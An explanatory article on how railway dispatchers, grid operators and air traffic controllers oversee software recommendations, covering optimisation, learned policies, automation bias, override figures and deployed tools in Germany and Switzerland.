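# Human oversight of AI advice in railway, power grid and other dispatch control rooms

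## What do controllers decide, and what does the software do for them?

A controller directs a network in real time. Train dispatchers and signallers decide which train uses which piece of track, and when. Grid operators keep the power on each high-voltage line below what the line can carry. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and emergency dispatchers send out ambulances, fire engines and police. All of them depend on software. Much of it only displays the network, but decision-support tools forecast, warn or recommend, and leave the decision to the controller. A recommendation is the specific action, or set of options, that such a tool proposes. Human oversight means that the controller judges the proposal and can refuse it, which is much harder in some jobs than in others.

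*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, compares decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic, with help from companies that run them. In all three, capacity is short, forecasts are uncertain, aims conflict, several people have a say, and the number of possible actions is enormous. The deadlines and the consequences of a mistake differ.

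### Which late train goes first

Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, give a typical case from the German network. A slow train is on time, a faster one is three minutes late, and both are heading for the same station. The dispatcher can keep the slow train in front, which delays the fast one further, or make the slow train wait while the fast one overtakes. Railway engineers call this a conflict, meaning that both trains would be using the same track at once if they ran at their planned speeds. Conflicts lead to unplanned braking or stopping, according to *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026). One train has to wait because most railways divide their track into block sections that hold one train at a time, as explained in *DISPLIB* (2025), a library of test problems for dispatching software.

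Which train should go first depends partly on where the railway measures punctuality. In Britain, when two trains arrive at a junction together, the signaller applies the policy for that control panel. Collier, in *Research short*, an article from the British rail safety body RSSB, notes that some of these policies aim for punctuality at the final destination and others for punctuality at every station on the way. The same two trains could therefore run in a different order under each type of policy. RSSB's researchers found that "first come, first served" was often among the most useful rules.

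The dispatcher has minutes to make this decision. Zieger and Richta write that looking 20 minutes ahead is often enough, because too much changes after that. A wrong choice causes delay, which on a busy line spreads to trains that were nowhere near the junction. For their 1999 paper *Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*, Roth, Malsch and colleagues watched eight dispatchers in an American centre where passenger trains had to stay within five minutes of schedule. Routing punctual trains was easy, but replanning was hard when tracks were closed and both late trains and maintenance crews needed the same rails.

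The work also involved a lot of talking. The American dispatchers spoke by radio with train drivers, yard staff and track workers, and warned the neighbouring dispatcher if trains were about to arrive out of order. In Germany, the dispatcher watches a long corridor but does not set the signals. Zieger and Richta describe a dispatcher who reads a recommendation in one window, finds the trains in another, then telephones the local signal setter, who carries out the change.

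### How to relieve a line before it overloads

A power line heats up as it carries more current, and above a certain temperature it is no longer safe to run. Congestion is a power flow that would overload a line or transformer. Grid operators usually have to resolve it before anything has gone wrong.

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives a training example in which the operator has to act although every line is within its limit. Three parallel lines connect two substations. One is out of service, and the other two each carry 70% of their limit. If one of these fails, its load moves to the last line. The operator can add the two loads mentally and get 140% of the limit, while a full simulation gives 134.8%.

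The principle behind this is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components in service to stay within limits after losing any one of them. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) gives the rule legal force in Europe. Under EU definitions, a grid is in its normal state if it would stay within limits after any loss on an official list, counting the remedies the operator has ready. It is in an alert state if it is within limits now but a listed loss would push it over one despite those remedies. It is in an emergency state once it exceeds a limit. The definitions also allow some brief overloads that do no physical damage, which gives the operator a little time to respond.

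Nobody can check every possible component loss by hand, so a program called contingency analysis removes one component at a time from a model of the grid and recalculates the flows. A single run for the western American grid can include more than 9,000 cases. North American rules require an assessment every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities do one every five minutes.

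These calculations need a consistent picture of the system to start from. Software called the state estimator builds it from thousands of readings, some of which are missing or wrong. If the meters at a substation show more power coming in than going out, at least one meter must be off. According to the software vendor ETAP, the estimator looks for obvious errors, fills the gaps with calculated values, and then works out voltages and flows for the whole system. Contingency analysis uses the result, so a switch recorded in the wrong position can make the list of dangers wrong too. Both programs are conventional numerical software. Anderson and colleagues found that few, if any, machine-learning versions of contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms, because the layout of the grid keeps changing and valid training data is hard to assemble.

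Operators try free remedies first, such as switching a line in or out, and then ones that cost money, mainly changing how much each power station produces. They cut off customers only as a last resort. In North America, the operator tests the plan against other possible losses and submits it to a reliability coordinator, who oversees the wider region. Operators may also need to instruct field crews and other control centres, and most of this communication is by voice.

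Operators must clear the most serious violations within 15 to 30 minutes. They may have to decide long before a deadline, because some actions are slow. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, point out that switching a line is quick, whereas starting a power station can take a few hours. Mussi and colleagues define the Last Time To Decide as the deadline minus the time the action needs. If a line will overload at 18:00 and the power station needs two hours, the operator must decide by 16:00. Advice that arrives at 17:00 is useful only if it proposes a faster action.

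Situation awareness is a controller's grasp of what is happening on the network and what will happen next. Anderson and colleagues divide it into perceiving, comprehending and projecting. In the training example, the operator sees that one line is out, understands that two lines are carrying what three normally carry, and foresees the 140%. An operator who only sees that the line is out has read the screen correctly but missed the danger.

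### How to keep two aircraft apart

Each air traffic controller in a team handles one block of airspace, called a sector, and issues instructions that pilots must obey. If two aircraft are converging at the same height, the controller can tell one to turn, climb or descend. The controller has to act soon because aircraft "cannot be parked or paused" (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026).

Controllers normally settle such conflicts several minutes ahead, according to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety bulletin on collision avoidance. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes a controller who was busy with another conflict and did not tell a Boeing 737 to descend until it was slightly less than 5 nautical miles from an ATR 72 approaching head-on at the same height. At a combined speed of 500 knots (a round figure, for illustration), two aircraft close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 36 seconds. In that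 time a controller has to assess the situation, find a solution and radio it to the crews. If the solution sends an aircraft towards another sector, the controller there needs to know too. At worst, a mistake leads to a collision, but far more often it leads to a detour, a delay or a fright.

Software supports this work in many ways, but *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that after more than five decades of research, no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. Supervisors split sectors when traffic builds up and merge them when it thins out, and may plan these changes an hour or two ahead. Bad advice about sectors would affect aircraft indirectly, by leaving a controller with too many of them.

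### What stands between bad advice and an accident

All three networks have a protective layer of equipment that serves only to prevent collisions or damage. The advisory layer, which produces forecasts and recommendations, sits on top of it. How much harm a bad recommendation can do depends largely on what the protective layer can stop.

On the railway, a safety system called the interlocking can stop a lot of bad advice from being carried out. Before a signal clears, the interlocking locks the points (the movable rails that steer a train) and blocks every conflicting movement. Pachl (2021), in *Railway Signalling Principles*, notes that a person or an automatic system may request a route. The checks are the same in both cases. The interlocking will allow a route that puts an express behind a slow freight train, which makes passengers late, but it will block one that sends both trains onto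 the same piece of track. Bad advice on a railway therefore usually causes delay rather than a collision.

The interlocking can fail, and it does not cover everything. Pachl explains that if a signal does not clear, the operator must first find out whether a conflicting train is still in the way. If the fault is technical, staff have to establish a safe route on their own responsibility, and a mistake at that point can be dangerous. The interlocking also does not fully protect people on the track. In the study by Roth and colleagues, a crew asked for protection on one track but headed towards another that was still open to trains. No interlocking would have caught the mistake, but a dispatcher overheard the track worker leading the crew and set the signals to stop.

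On the grid, by contrast, a protection relay disconnects a line or transformer that has gone past its limit, which protects the equipment but not necessarily the supply. The power moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. This can end in a regional blackout even when every relay works as designed. Anderson and colleagues warn that contingency analysis generally leaves out these follow-on disconnections. Most bad advice to a grid operator will only waste money, by running an expensive power station unnecessarily. But advice that misses a real N-1 problem leaves the grid without the margin that stops one fault from causing others.

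The last protection against a mid-air collision is a device on board the aircraft. It first warns the pilots about nearby traffic, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022). If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots must follow this even against the controller's orders, under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. One reason to give the device priority is that it updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than ground radar does, according to SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*. But the pilot has only seconds to act, and the device works only if the pilot complies. In the case of the 737 and the ATR 72, the device issued an advisory to the ATR's pilot to descend just after the controller had told the 737 to descend.

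So there is less to stop a controller's error in air traffic control or on the power grid than on the railway, and the same is true of any advice that led to it.

### From showing data to acting alone

Software can take over more or less of a decision. The steps below run from least to most.

| Step | Control-room example | What the controller still does |
|---|---|---|
| Showing data | A display marks a power line as out of service | Notices the problem and solves it |
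| Forecasting | A program predicts when a late train will arrive | Judges whether it matters |
| Warning | An alert flags two converging aircraft | Finds a solution |
| Offering options | A tool lists several ways to relieve a line | Chooses one, or looks for another |
| Recommending one action | A tool proposes that the fast train overtake | Accepts or rejects |
| Acting unless stopped | Software sets a train's route by the timetable | Notices in time and steps in |
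| Acting alone | A control loop adjusts power stations to match demand | Supervises and changes the settings |

The biggest change comes when software goes from recommending actions to taking them unless a dispatcher stops it. A dispatcher too busy to look at a recommendation in effect rejects it in the first case but accepts it in the second. Mussi and colleagues describe a stage between the two, "management by consent", in which software carries out a plan after a human approves it. At the most automated stage, people only revise what the software has already done. In a highly automated railway, they might adjust the software's priorities and delay thresholds and let it manage individual trains.

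A single control room can use several levels of automation at once. On the power grid, simple control loops have long acted on their own, while operators mostly search by hand for ways to relieve an overloaded line and test them in a simulator. Operators can remain responsible even when software does the work. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that human operators in air traffic management bear ultimate responsibility for safety, whatever tools they use.

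### Overrides, automation bias and disuse

An override is a controller's decision to reject, change or pre-empt what the software recommends or is about to do. Suppose the tool in the German example recommends letting the fast train overtake the slow one, but the dispatcher has just heard on the radio that the fast train has engine trouble. Keeping the slow train in front is then an override, and probably a good one. Doing so out of habit would also be an override, because the term covers both good and bad decisions.

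Automation bias means following wrong advice, or missing a problem because the software did not report it. A grid operator might see an empty list of dangers and take no action, when the list is empty because the model contains an error. Similarly, Mussi and colleagues warn that an operator who trusts AI recommendations too much may neglect to relieve a congested line by hand, and the failure may spread.

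Disuse is the opposite failing, in which controllers ignore or switch off software whose advice would have helped. It need not come from distrust. Zieger and Richta report that German dispatchers leave recommendations unused especially when conflicts pile up, and attribute this to the extra window and the telephone call that each change requires. Where the advice was sound, this is disuse, and it happens when dispatchers most need help.

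## How is a recommendation worked out, and what does it leave out?

The software calculates a recommendation using a model, a simplified description of the network. It needs current data, a forecast of the next minutes or hours, and an objective, which is a number it tries to make as small as possible. Some calculations are short. For example, to balance supply and demand on a grid, a tool may only have to work down the merit order, the ranking of available power offers from cheapest to most expensive. Reordering late trains or rerouting power takes far more computation, because each choice affects the others and there are too many combinations to try them all.

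Railways still rely mostly on mathematical optimisation, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. The newer grid tools search through possible switching actions and calculate the effect of each. Researchers in both fields also train programs by trial and error in simulators.

### Putting late trains in order

The software has to choose when each train enters each piece of track on its route. *An Efficient MaxSAT-DDD Approach for Train Rescheduling via Precedence Propagation* (Kieu, Nguyen and To, 2026) defines the problem with only three rules. A train may not enter a piece of track before its earliest permitted time. It may not enter the next piece until it has had time to cross the current one. When two trains need the same piece, the second must wait until the first has cleared it, plus a safety margin. The resulting minimum time between their entries is called the headway. If the trains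 enter at times t₁ and t₂, and require headways h₁ and h₂ behind them, then either t₂ ≥ t₁ + h₁ or t₁ ≥ t₂ + h₂.

In their example, Train 1 takes 3 minutes to reach a shared stretch of line and Train 2 takes 5. The stretch has two sections, which take 4 and 3 minutes to cross. If both trains set off together, Train 1 occupies the first section from minute 3 to minute 7, but Train 2 arrives at minute 5. Holding Train 2 for two minutes removes this conflict and another on the second section. If Train 2 went first, it would clear the first section at minute 9, and Train 1 would have to wait six minutes. If a minute of delay counts the same for both trains, Train 1 should go first.

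The "either/or" makes larger cases hard. Every pair of trains that needs the same track adds a choice between two orders, so 20 such pairs give over a million combinations. Solvers avoid working through them all by ruling out whole groups. Suppose a solver has found a plan with 10 minutes of total delay and can show that every plan with Train 2 in front has at least 12 minutes. It can then drop all those plans without examining them.

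This also guarantees that the plan is within a known distance of the best possible one. At any moment, the solver has a best plan so far and a lower limit that no plan can beat. The difference between them, called the gap, is the most that further searching could improve the plan. The German tool that Zieger and Richta describe has 60 seconds to search, and its result is passed on only if it is within 10% of the best possible.

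The choice of objective affects how long the calculation takes. Kieu and colleagues tested their method on 72 cases from a busy Norwegian line, with up to 30 trains. When the penalty for a delay rose only as a train passed set thresholds, the method found a provably best plan in every case, in 23 milliseconds on average. When every extra minute added to the penalty, it solved 60 of the 72 cases within two minutes each, while a commercial solver with a more conventional formulation solved them all. Their model also fixes each train's route, so it can deal with minor delays but not with a blocked line, where a dispatcher would divert or cancel trains.

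Larger problems with a choice of routes remain difficult. *DISPLIB* describes a competition with cases of up to 505 trains. Teams had 10 minutes of computing time for each case, although a dispatcher can usually wait only one or two minutes. Only a few teams found a workable plan for every case, and no team found the best plan for all of them.

A plan can obey every rule in the model and still be impossible to carry out. *DISPLIB* gives the example of two trains facing each other on neighbouring sections of single track. If the model assumes that a train clears a section instantly, both trains can move at the same moment and swap places, as if they had driven through each other. The modeller has to add a rule to prevent this. So "optimal" here means the best plan in the model, and the plan's quality depends on how accurate the model is.

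### Rerouting power

Power spreads over every available path in a grid according to the electrical properties of the lines, so operators redirect it by changing the paths. They can switch off a line or split a substation. Lines meet in a substation at heavy conductors called busbars, and opening the switch that joins two busbars reroutes the power. Operators can also change how much each power station produces, which is called redispatch and costs more. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*.

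Their search tool, which two European TSOs are testing, works in three stages. It first lists the possible actions and drops any that would cut off part of the grid. On one of the two grids, this left 168,596 ways to rearrange a substation and 318 lines that could be switched off. Choosing up to three rearrangements and two lines gives about 10¹⁹ combinations.

The tool then makes random changes to the grid layout, combines promising layouts, and calculates the power flows for each new one, as it stands and after each listed component failure. It scores the layouts mainly by how much overload remains. It uses the "DC approximation", a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage variations, which made it fast enough to test 768,064 layouts in three minutes. It keeps the best layout for each level of complexity, so that a complicated layout cannot replace a simple one that is nearly as good.

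In the last stage, a full "AC" calculation checks the most promising layouts. Only 16.9% of them passed on the grid for which Westerbeck and colleagues give figures, so most of the tool's advice would have been bad without this stage. About a quarter failed because the quick calculation had shown an improvement but the full one showed none, or showed more overloaded lines. In many other cases the full calculation did not reach an answer, possibly because the voltage would have collapsed.

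The whole process takes less than 15 minutes, which leaves operators some time to examine the results. They need that time because the tool does not check short-circuit currents or whether the grid would remain stable just after a disturbance. Operators have to request those studies themselves.

A better score does not always mean a better plan. In one case, the overload was 2,637 megawatts. The best-scoring layout cut it to 905 by switching off two lines and splitting two substations. Switching off two lines without splitting any substations cut it to 918. Westerbeck and colleagues write that the difference barely exceeds a normal forecast error, and that operators would probably choose the simpler plan.

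Operators also cannot always judge a plan by testing one piece of it, and accepting only part of a plan may be worse than rejecting it all. Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026), in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization*, describe two overloaded lines running in parallel. Switching off one makes things worse because its load moves to the other, but switching off both can solve the problem by sending the power along a different route. In 28 of the 107 optimal two-action plans they examined on artificial grids, at least one action would have raised the cost if taken alone.

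Donkiewicz and colleagues choose switching and redispatch together, and their method can prove that a plan is the best one in the model. In one forecast hour on the German grid, a single failure would have pushed two circuits to 132% and 130% of their limits. Splitting a substation into three reduced these loads to 107% and 110%, and redispatch removed the remaining overloads. The simulated cost was a fifth lower than with redispatch alone. Over 71 past days, an earlier version of the method cut the simulated volume of redispatch by about 7% compared with no switching at all. German operators already switch lines by hand, so this figure doesn't show how much redispatch the method would save them.

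### Learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning does most of its computing in advance. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. This training produces a policy, usually a neural network, which takes in the state of the rail or power network and returns an action. A trained policy can choose an action in a fraction of a second, even where a fresh search would take minutes.

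The standard open simulator for railways is Flatland. Its trains move between the square cells of a map and break down at random. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for it in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*. One decides when a train may enter the network, and the other decides at each junction whether the train keeps to its planned path, takes another or stops. The researchers trained both to imitate a slower program that searched ahead, and removed the examples in which a train failed to arrive.

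Castagna and colleagues tested the policies with 7 to 80 trains. With 80, about half the trains reached their destinations before time ran out, more than with any rival method, and no more than 5% became deadlocked. With 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planning method got the most trains to their destinations. The researchers deliberately crowded the map by running every train at the same speed, so the result with 80 trains does not predict how many would arrive on a real railway. The map also measured only 35 by 30 cells, the trains exchanged information perfectly, and reducing delay was not the main aim. The researchers acknowledge that earlier learned policies often did worse than conventional optimisation.

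Grid2Op is the equivalent for power grids. It simulates changing demand and generation, line limits, and the chain of disconnections that can follow an overload. A series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network is based on it. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) used it in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* to compare several methods over simulated weeks of 2,017 five-minute steps. Their own method does nothing until the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold. A neural network then predicts the risk of overload after each possible action, and a policy chooses from the safest few hundred.

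On a grid with 14 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy's method kept the power on for the whole week, while a standard learned policy averaged 1,679 steps, or nearly six days. The largest grid, a version of a standard 118-node test case, was much harder, and a simulated attacker could disconnect up to three lines at a time. The standard policy lasted 113 steps there, or about nine hours, and the new method lasted a day and a half. A specialised program built on an earlier competition winner did best, at two and a half days, but no method came close to completing the week. Dogoulis and Cordy used only five test weeks per grid, but the differences between the methods are large.

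The specialised program also works on only that one grid. Moving it to another would mean rebuilding its list of useful actions, which would take a huge amount of computing time, and the layout of a real grid keeps changing.

Successful programs in this field rarely rely on trial and error alone. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) lists past competition winners, including some that imitated good examples, one that searched ahead, and one that added hand-written rules. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on an EU research project, mentions an imitation-based program that outperformed deep reinforcement learning. The project also simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well such programs cope, but a program still cannot learn about anything its simulator leaves out.

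### Two trains and a missed bus

Sound calculations can still lead to bad advice, as in this invented example. Express A, carrying 400 people, and late local train B, carrying 80, reach a junction at the same time. Sending A first delays B by 3 minutes, and sending B first delays A by 2 minutes. But if A goes first, 60 of the people on B will miss a bus and wait 30 minutes for the next one.

| What counts as a cost | A first | B first | Better choice |
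|---|---|---|---|
| Train-minutes | 3 | 2 | B |
| Passenger-minutes on the trains | 3 × 80 = 240 | 2 × 400 = 800 | A |
| Passenger-minutes including the bus | 240 + 60 × 30 = 2,040 | 800 | B |

Suppose the tool counts passenger-minutes of delay on the trains and recommends sending A first. Leaving the bus aside, that advice could be wrong because the data is wrong. The tool may assume that A is carrying its usual 400 people when today it has only 100. Sending B first would then cause 200 passenger-minutes of delay instead of 800. B should go first whenever A has fewer than 120 people on board.

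A wrong forecast can make the recommendation wrong. If A clears the junction at normal speed, B loses only 3 minutes. If A is slow and B loses 11 minutes, sending A first causes 880 passenger-minutes of delay and is the worse choice. A smaller error would not change the advice, because A should still go first as long as B loses less than 10 minutes.

A recommendation can be wrong even when the data and the forecast are perfect, if the tool has the wrong objective. A tool that counts train-minutes will send B first, delaying 400 people to spare 80 a slightly longer wait. Some researchers include passengers in the problem, as in *Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with flexible train composition* (2025). The German tool instead adds up delay at passenger stops, weighted by each train's priority.

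The model does not include buses, so more accurate passenger counts would not help. The advice would be wrong even if only 19 of the 60 people missed the connection.

Counting train-minutes gives the right answer here only by luck. A dispatcher who followed that advice and saw everyone catch the bus might conclude that the tool was good at protecting connections.

### What a controller is placed to notice

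Controllers have the best chance of spotting facts outside the model, because they talk to people and the software usually does not. The dispatcher may have heard about the bus from the driver of B. The German tool also leaves out clashes in which two journeys need the same crew or carriages, partly because it lacks the data, and a dispatcher may well know about those. GridOptions, a Dutch tool for planning grid switching, leaves the final choice to operators, who may have information that the computation lacked (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*).

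In the German grid study, Donkiewicz and colleagues showed seven of their plans to staff from all four of the country's transmission system operators. Each plan passed the full power-flow check, and the staff considered all seven plausible. But they pointed out that some actions might not be worth the effort involved, such as coordinating with power plant staff. The software had left that effort out of its costs.

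Controllers will not catch everything a model omits. To save time, some grid tools identify which component failures look dangerous before any switching and test only those. Donkiewicz and colleagues found a case in which the switching made one of the omitted failures dangerous. A final check of all the failures revealed it. An operator would have had little chance of finding it by eye among roughly a thousand.

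A controller needs a second source to notice wrong data. For example, a guard on train A can report that the train is half empty. But if the tool and the controller's screen take a switch position from the same faulty record, the advice will match the screen and look correct.

Forecasts are easier to question when the situation is familiar. For example, a dispatcher may know that a certain freight train always loses time on a hill. Grid operators can rely less on experience than they used to because, according to *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026), wind and solar power can produce flows quite unlike those they have seen before. Viebahn and colleagues say that the data for day-ahead planning usually has some flaws, and suggest retesting plans later against real-time measurements.

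A wrong objective is probably the hardest fault to notice from the control desk. A dispatcher might object to holding a full express for a nearly empty local train, but most cases are less obvious, and each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only over hundreds of decisions, so an analyst with the records is more likely to see it. Specialists make this kind of mistake too. German law requires TSOs to minimise the cost of planned redispatch, yet Donkiewicz and colleagues often met people who treated its volume as its cost. Some of the researchers' cheapest plans moved more power, so an operator who judged them by volume would have rejected good advice.

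Learned policies can have all four problems and two more, one of which is unfamiliar states. Westerbeck and colleagues say learned policies give rapid answers in situations that match their training data. In other situations, a policy still returns an action, which may look no different from a good one. An optimiser calculates its answer to each new situation from its rules, so an unusual situation need not be a problem if the rules still hold. Researchers, including some in the EU project, are working on ways to attach a measure of uncertainty to a policy's output.

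The other problem is that a policy does not provide readable reasons. In the two-train example, the controller can see the optimiser's two totals, 240 and 800, and what went into them, and so can notice that the bus was not counted. A policy's recommendation of A has no such breakdown. Zieger and Richta give this as a reason for not letting machine learning choose the recommendations. Their company must treat all train operators equally, and it would struggle to show that a "black box" had done so. The company uses machine learning only to suggest a starting point for the solver's search.

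Optimisers can be hard to follow too. When a plan involves hundreds of interacting choices, a small optimality gap shows that no other plan would score much better, but not why a particular train has to wait. Designers can also make a learned policy safer by testing each proposed action in a simulator before showing it to the controller. This would catch an action that overloads a power line, but it would catch the missed bus only if the simulator included buses.

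## Where is AI advice in use, and who carries it out?

Most AI advice for control rooms is still on trial, and a person usually carries it out. The label "AI" also covers a good deal of conventional software. Hannah Richta, who leads the team that develops the German dispatching tool, suggests in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (2025) asking which technology is behind it whenever somebody mentions AI. The question also applies to that tool, which the company presents as AI but which works mainly by mathematical optimisation.

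The table runs from software that acts only in simulators to software that acts by itself on a real power grid.

| System | Status | What the software does | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4REALNET assistants for grids, railways and air traffic | Research | Recommends actions or takes them, in simulators | Nobody on a real network |
| ADA-PMB, German railway | Pilots on selected lines | Recommends train orders and track changes | A signaller, usually after a dispatcher agrees |
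| Rail Control System, Swiss railway | In service since 2009 | Forecasts, detects conflicts, suggests solutions, advises drivers on speed | Railway staff, including drivers |
| Optimizer, Swiss power grid | In operation since 2025 | Chooses balancing energy and activates it | The software |

### From dispatcher to signaller in Germany

DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's national rail network, calls its tool ADA-PMB. The first pilot, now ended, began in 2020 on the Berlin S-Bahn, a suburban railway whose trains all run at the same speed. In November 2022 the company started a harder pilot between Frankfurt and Hanau, where long-distance, local and freight trains share the track. Richta (2025), in slides for a railway colloquium, lists several more pilots, including one in an area near Frankfurt with over 2,200 trains a day. By November 2025 the tool was active in four regions, according to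 Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*.

ADA-PMB monitors the trains in its area, the timetable, track closures and the routes already set. Every minute it produces new recommendations on overtaking, the order of trains where two lines merge, changes of track, and where two trains should pass each other on a single-track line. Trains keep moving while the solver works, so the program compares its plan with their latest positions before displaying anything. The dispatcher then sees which trains the advice concerns, where it applies, and how much time is left to arrange it.

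If the dispatcher agrees with a recommendation, they telephone the signaller, who checks that the change is safe before making it. Both must therefore agree before a recommendation is carried out. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2025), the German rail digitalisation programme, notes that staff also have to enter each change twice, once in the dispatching system and once in the signal box.

DB InfraGO plans to replace most of these calls. In the version Zieger and Richta describe, a warning symbol appears on the dispatcher's main screen beside the trains in conflict. The dispatcher clicks the symbol to see the proposal and its effects, then accepts or rejects the proposal. An accepted proposal goes to the signaller's screen, where the signaller can still reject it. The two need to talk only if they disagree.

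Replacing the call with a digital message should help most when many conflicts arise at once, which is when dispatchers now leave the advice unused. But a signaller who knows that a platform is unusually crowded might mention it during a call that has to take place anyway, whereas with a digital message, they have to recognise that the crowding matters and object.

Some lines have no separate dispatcher. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau, the signaller receives the recommendation, decides, does the safety check and authorises the movement. The tool gives these signallers help they didn't have before, but they have to judge its advice on top of their safety work, and nobody else gives a second opinion on which train should go first. As elsewhere on the railway, the likely result of a poor decision is delay.

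The wider roll-out has not happened yet. In its March report, Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German task force on rail reliability, stated that Germany was not yet using AI in train dispatching outside pilots. In November 2025, Richta told a conference that the recommendations would appear on dispatchers' main screens by December 2026 and that digital messages to signallers would work fully by the end of 2027. The task force gave a later date for the screens, early 2027. It wanted at least ten pilot lines during 2026 and a gradual roll-out from 2027.

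### Do German dispatchers follow the advice?

The best figures come from recommendations about merging trains around Frankfurt. Richta counts 7,183 cases in which staff followed the advice (about 70%) and 3,048 in which they did not. Trains that ran as the tool suggested gained an estimated 100 seconds on average against the timetable.

This is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the tool, because a dispatcher may already have had the same idea. The other 30% could include sensible overrides, advice that nobody had time to read, and calls that came too late. Only some of these would be disuse, and the total doesn't show how many.

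The 100-second figure also comes from ordinary traffic, in which dispatchers chose which advice to follow. If they followed it mostly when traffic was calm, those trains might have done better anyway. A fairer test would show the recommendations on randomly chosen days and hide them on the rest. The effect was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau, where, according to Richta, the measurements fell at the start or end of a journey. The task force quotes the result as "up to" 100 seconds, which is a much weaker claim than an average of 100.

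A gain of 100 seconds also does not necessarily make a train punctual, since a train running ten minutes late would still be more than eight minutes late. It might get a free platform it would otherwise have missed, or it might just wait at the next signal.

DB InfraGO belongs to the same group as Germany's largest train operator, so its tool could favour the group's own trains when recommending which company's train to hold back. Richta told the conference that the federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, checks rigorously for such bias. A dispatcher could hardly spot a slight bias from the control desk. The Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn reports that some train companies already distrust human dispatchers' decisions because they cannot see the reasons for them. It wants the railway to tell those affected the rules and the resulting decisions.

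Train companies have their own dispatchers, and Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) presents a separate tool for them, called KI Dispo. It is designed to get passengers to their destinations on time, while ADA-PMB is designed to improve punctuality across the whole network. The two could therefore give opposite advice about the same train even when both work as intended. For example, KI Dispo might recommend holding a train for 60 connecting passengers, while ADA-PMB recommends sending it off to clear the platform. The task force describes a "negotiator" component that would let ADA-PMB take the companies' proposals into account, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight those proposals get.

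### The Swiss Rail Control System

The Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) have used their Rail Control System in everyday work since 2009. Belgium adopted it in November 2016 to manage 5,000 trains a day, according to Global Railway Review's *The Swiss way to capacity optimisation for traffic management* (2017).

Zischek, who managed SBB's modernisation programme in about 2017, describes the system at that time in *The Swiss approach to traffic management optimisation*. Every two seconds, it forecast the movements of about 4,000 trains up to 90 minutes ahead. It detected trains that would need the same track and suggested solutions. It also flagged connections that passengers would miss and trains that would arrive too late to start their next journey.

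The forecasts and warnings need no approval, but they don't move any trains. When trains deviate from the timetable, a dispatcher decides what to do, according to *Disposition im Bahnverkehr*, Kohli's (2015) thesis on the software's usability. One add-on module, HOT, optimises traffic at bottlenecks such as the western approach to Zurich. Zischek doesn't say whether a dispatcher must approve HOT's plans, so his description is not evidence that the system reorders trains by itself.

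Another module, ADL, calculates a speed profile for each train that saves energy and avoids unnecessary braking, and sends it to the driver as advice. In 2017 it covered more than 1,500 trains and saved 136,000 kilowatt-hours a day. SBB put the saving for 2016 at about 50 gigawatt-hours, as much as a town of 12,500 households uses in a year. Zischek calls the speed profiles recommendations, so the driver can disregard them. The driver can see the track and feel how the train is braking, but can't see the wider traffic that the profile takes into account.

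Some older railway software leaves less to people than either of these systems. Britain's rule-based Automatic Route Setting (ARS), for instance, sets routes itself unless the signaller intervenes.

### Why railways keep AI out of safety functions

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that AI on the railway is "currently only applied to non-safety critical applications". They work for Alstom, which makes trains and signalling equipment, so this is one supplier's view of its industry.

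Their main reason is the failure rate that safety standards allow. At the strictest level, dangerous failures of a function must average less than one per 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. This level applies to the interlocking on the Copenhagen metro. Developers of machine-learning models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. A model that was 99% accurate and made one decision a minute would be wrong every 100 minutes on average. Many of those errors would be harmless, but under any plausible assumption about how many, dangerous errors would still be far more frequent than the standard allows.

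One of their examples of a job too dangerous for today's AI is detecting an obstacle on the rails. Yet China uses AI for a very similar job. Cameras and radar along high-speed lines automatically identify people and objects on the track, according to 安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, a news report on a briefing by the national railway regulator. The network had 56,000 cameras, and staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026. The regulator also announced new plans for AI in railway operations, but its examples of AI in use covered track surveillance and the safety of maintenance workers, not train dispatching.

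The two accounts are compatible if the Chinese railway uses the cameras in addition to its other precautions. An AI alarm that catches some intrusions makes a line safer, even if it misses others, as long as nobody relaxes those precautions because of it. If the railway removed a fence or stopped a patrol because of the cameras, the software would become safety-critical. The number of valid alarms doesn't show how reliable the system is, because it leaves out false alarms and missed intrusions.

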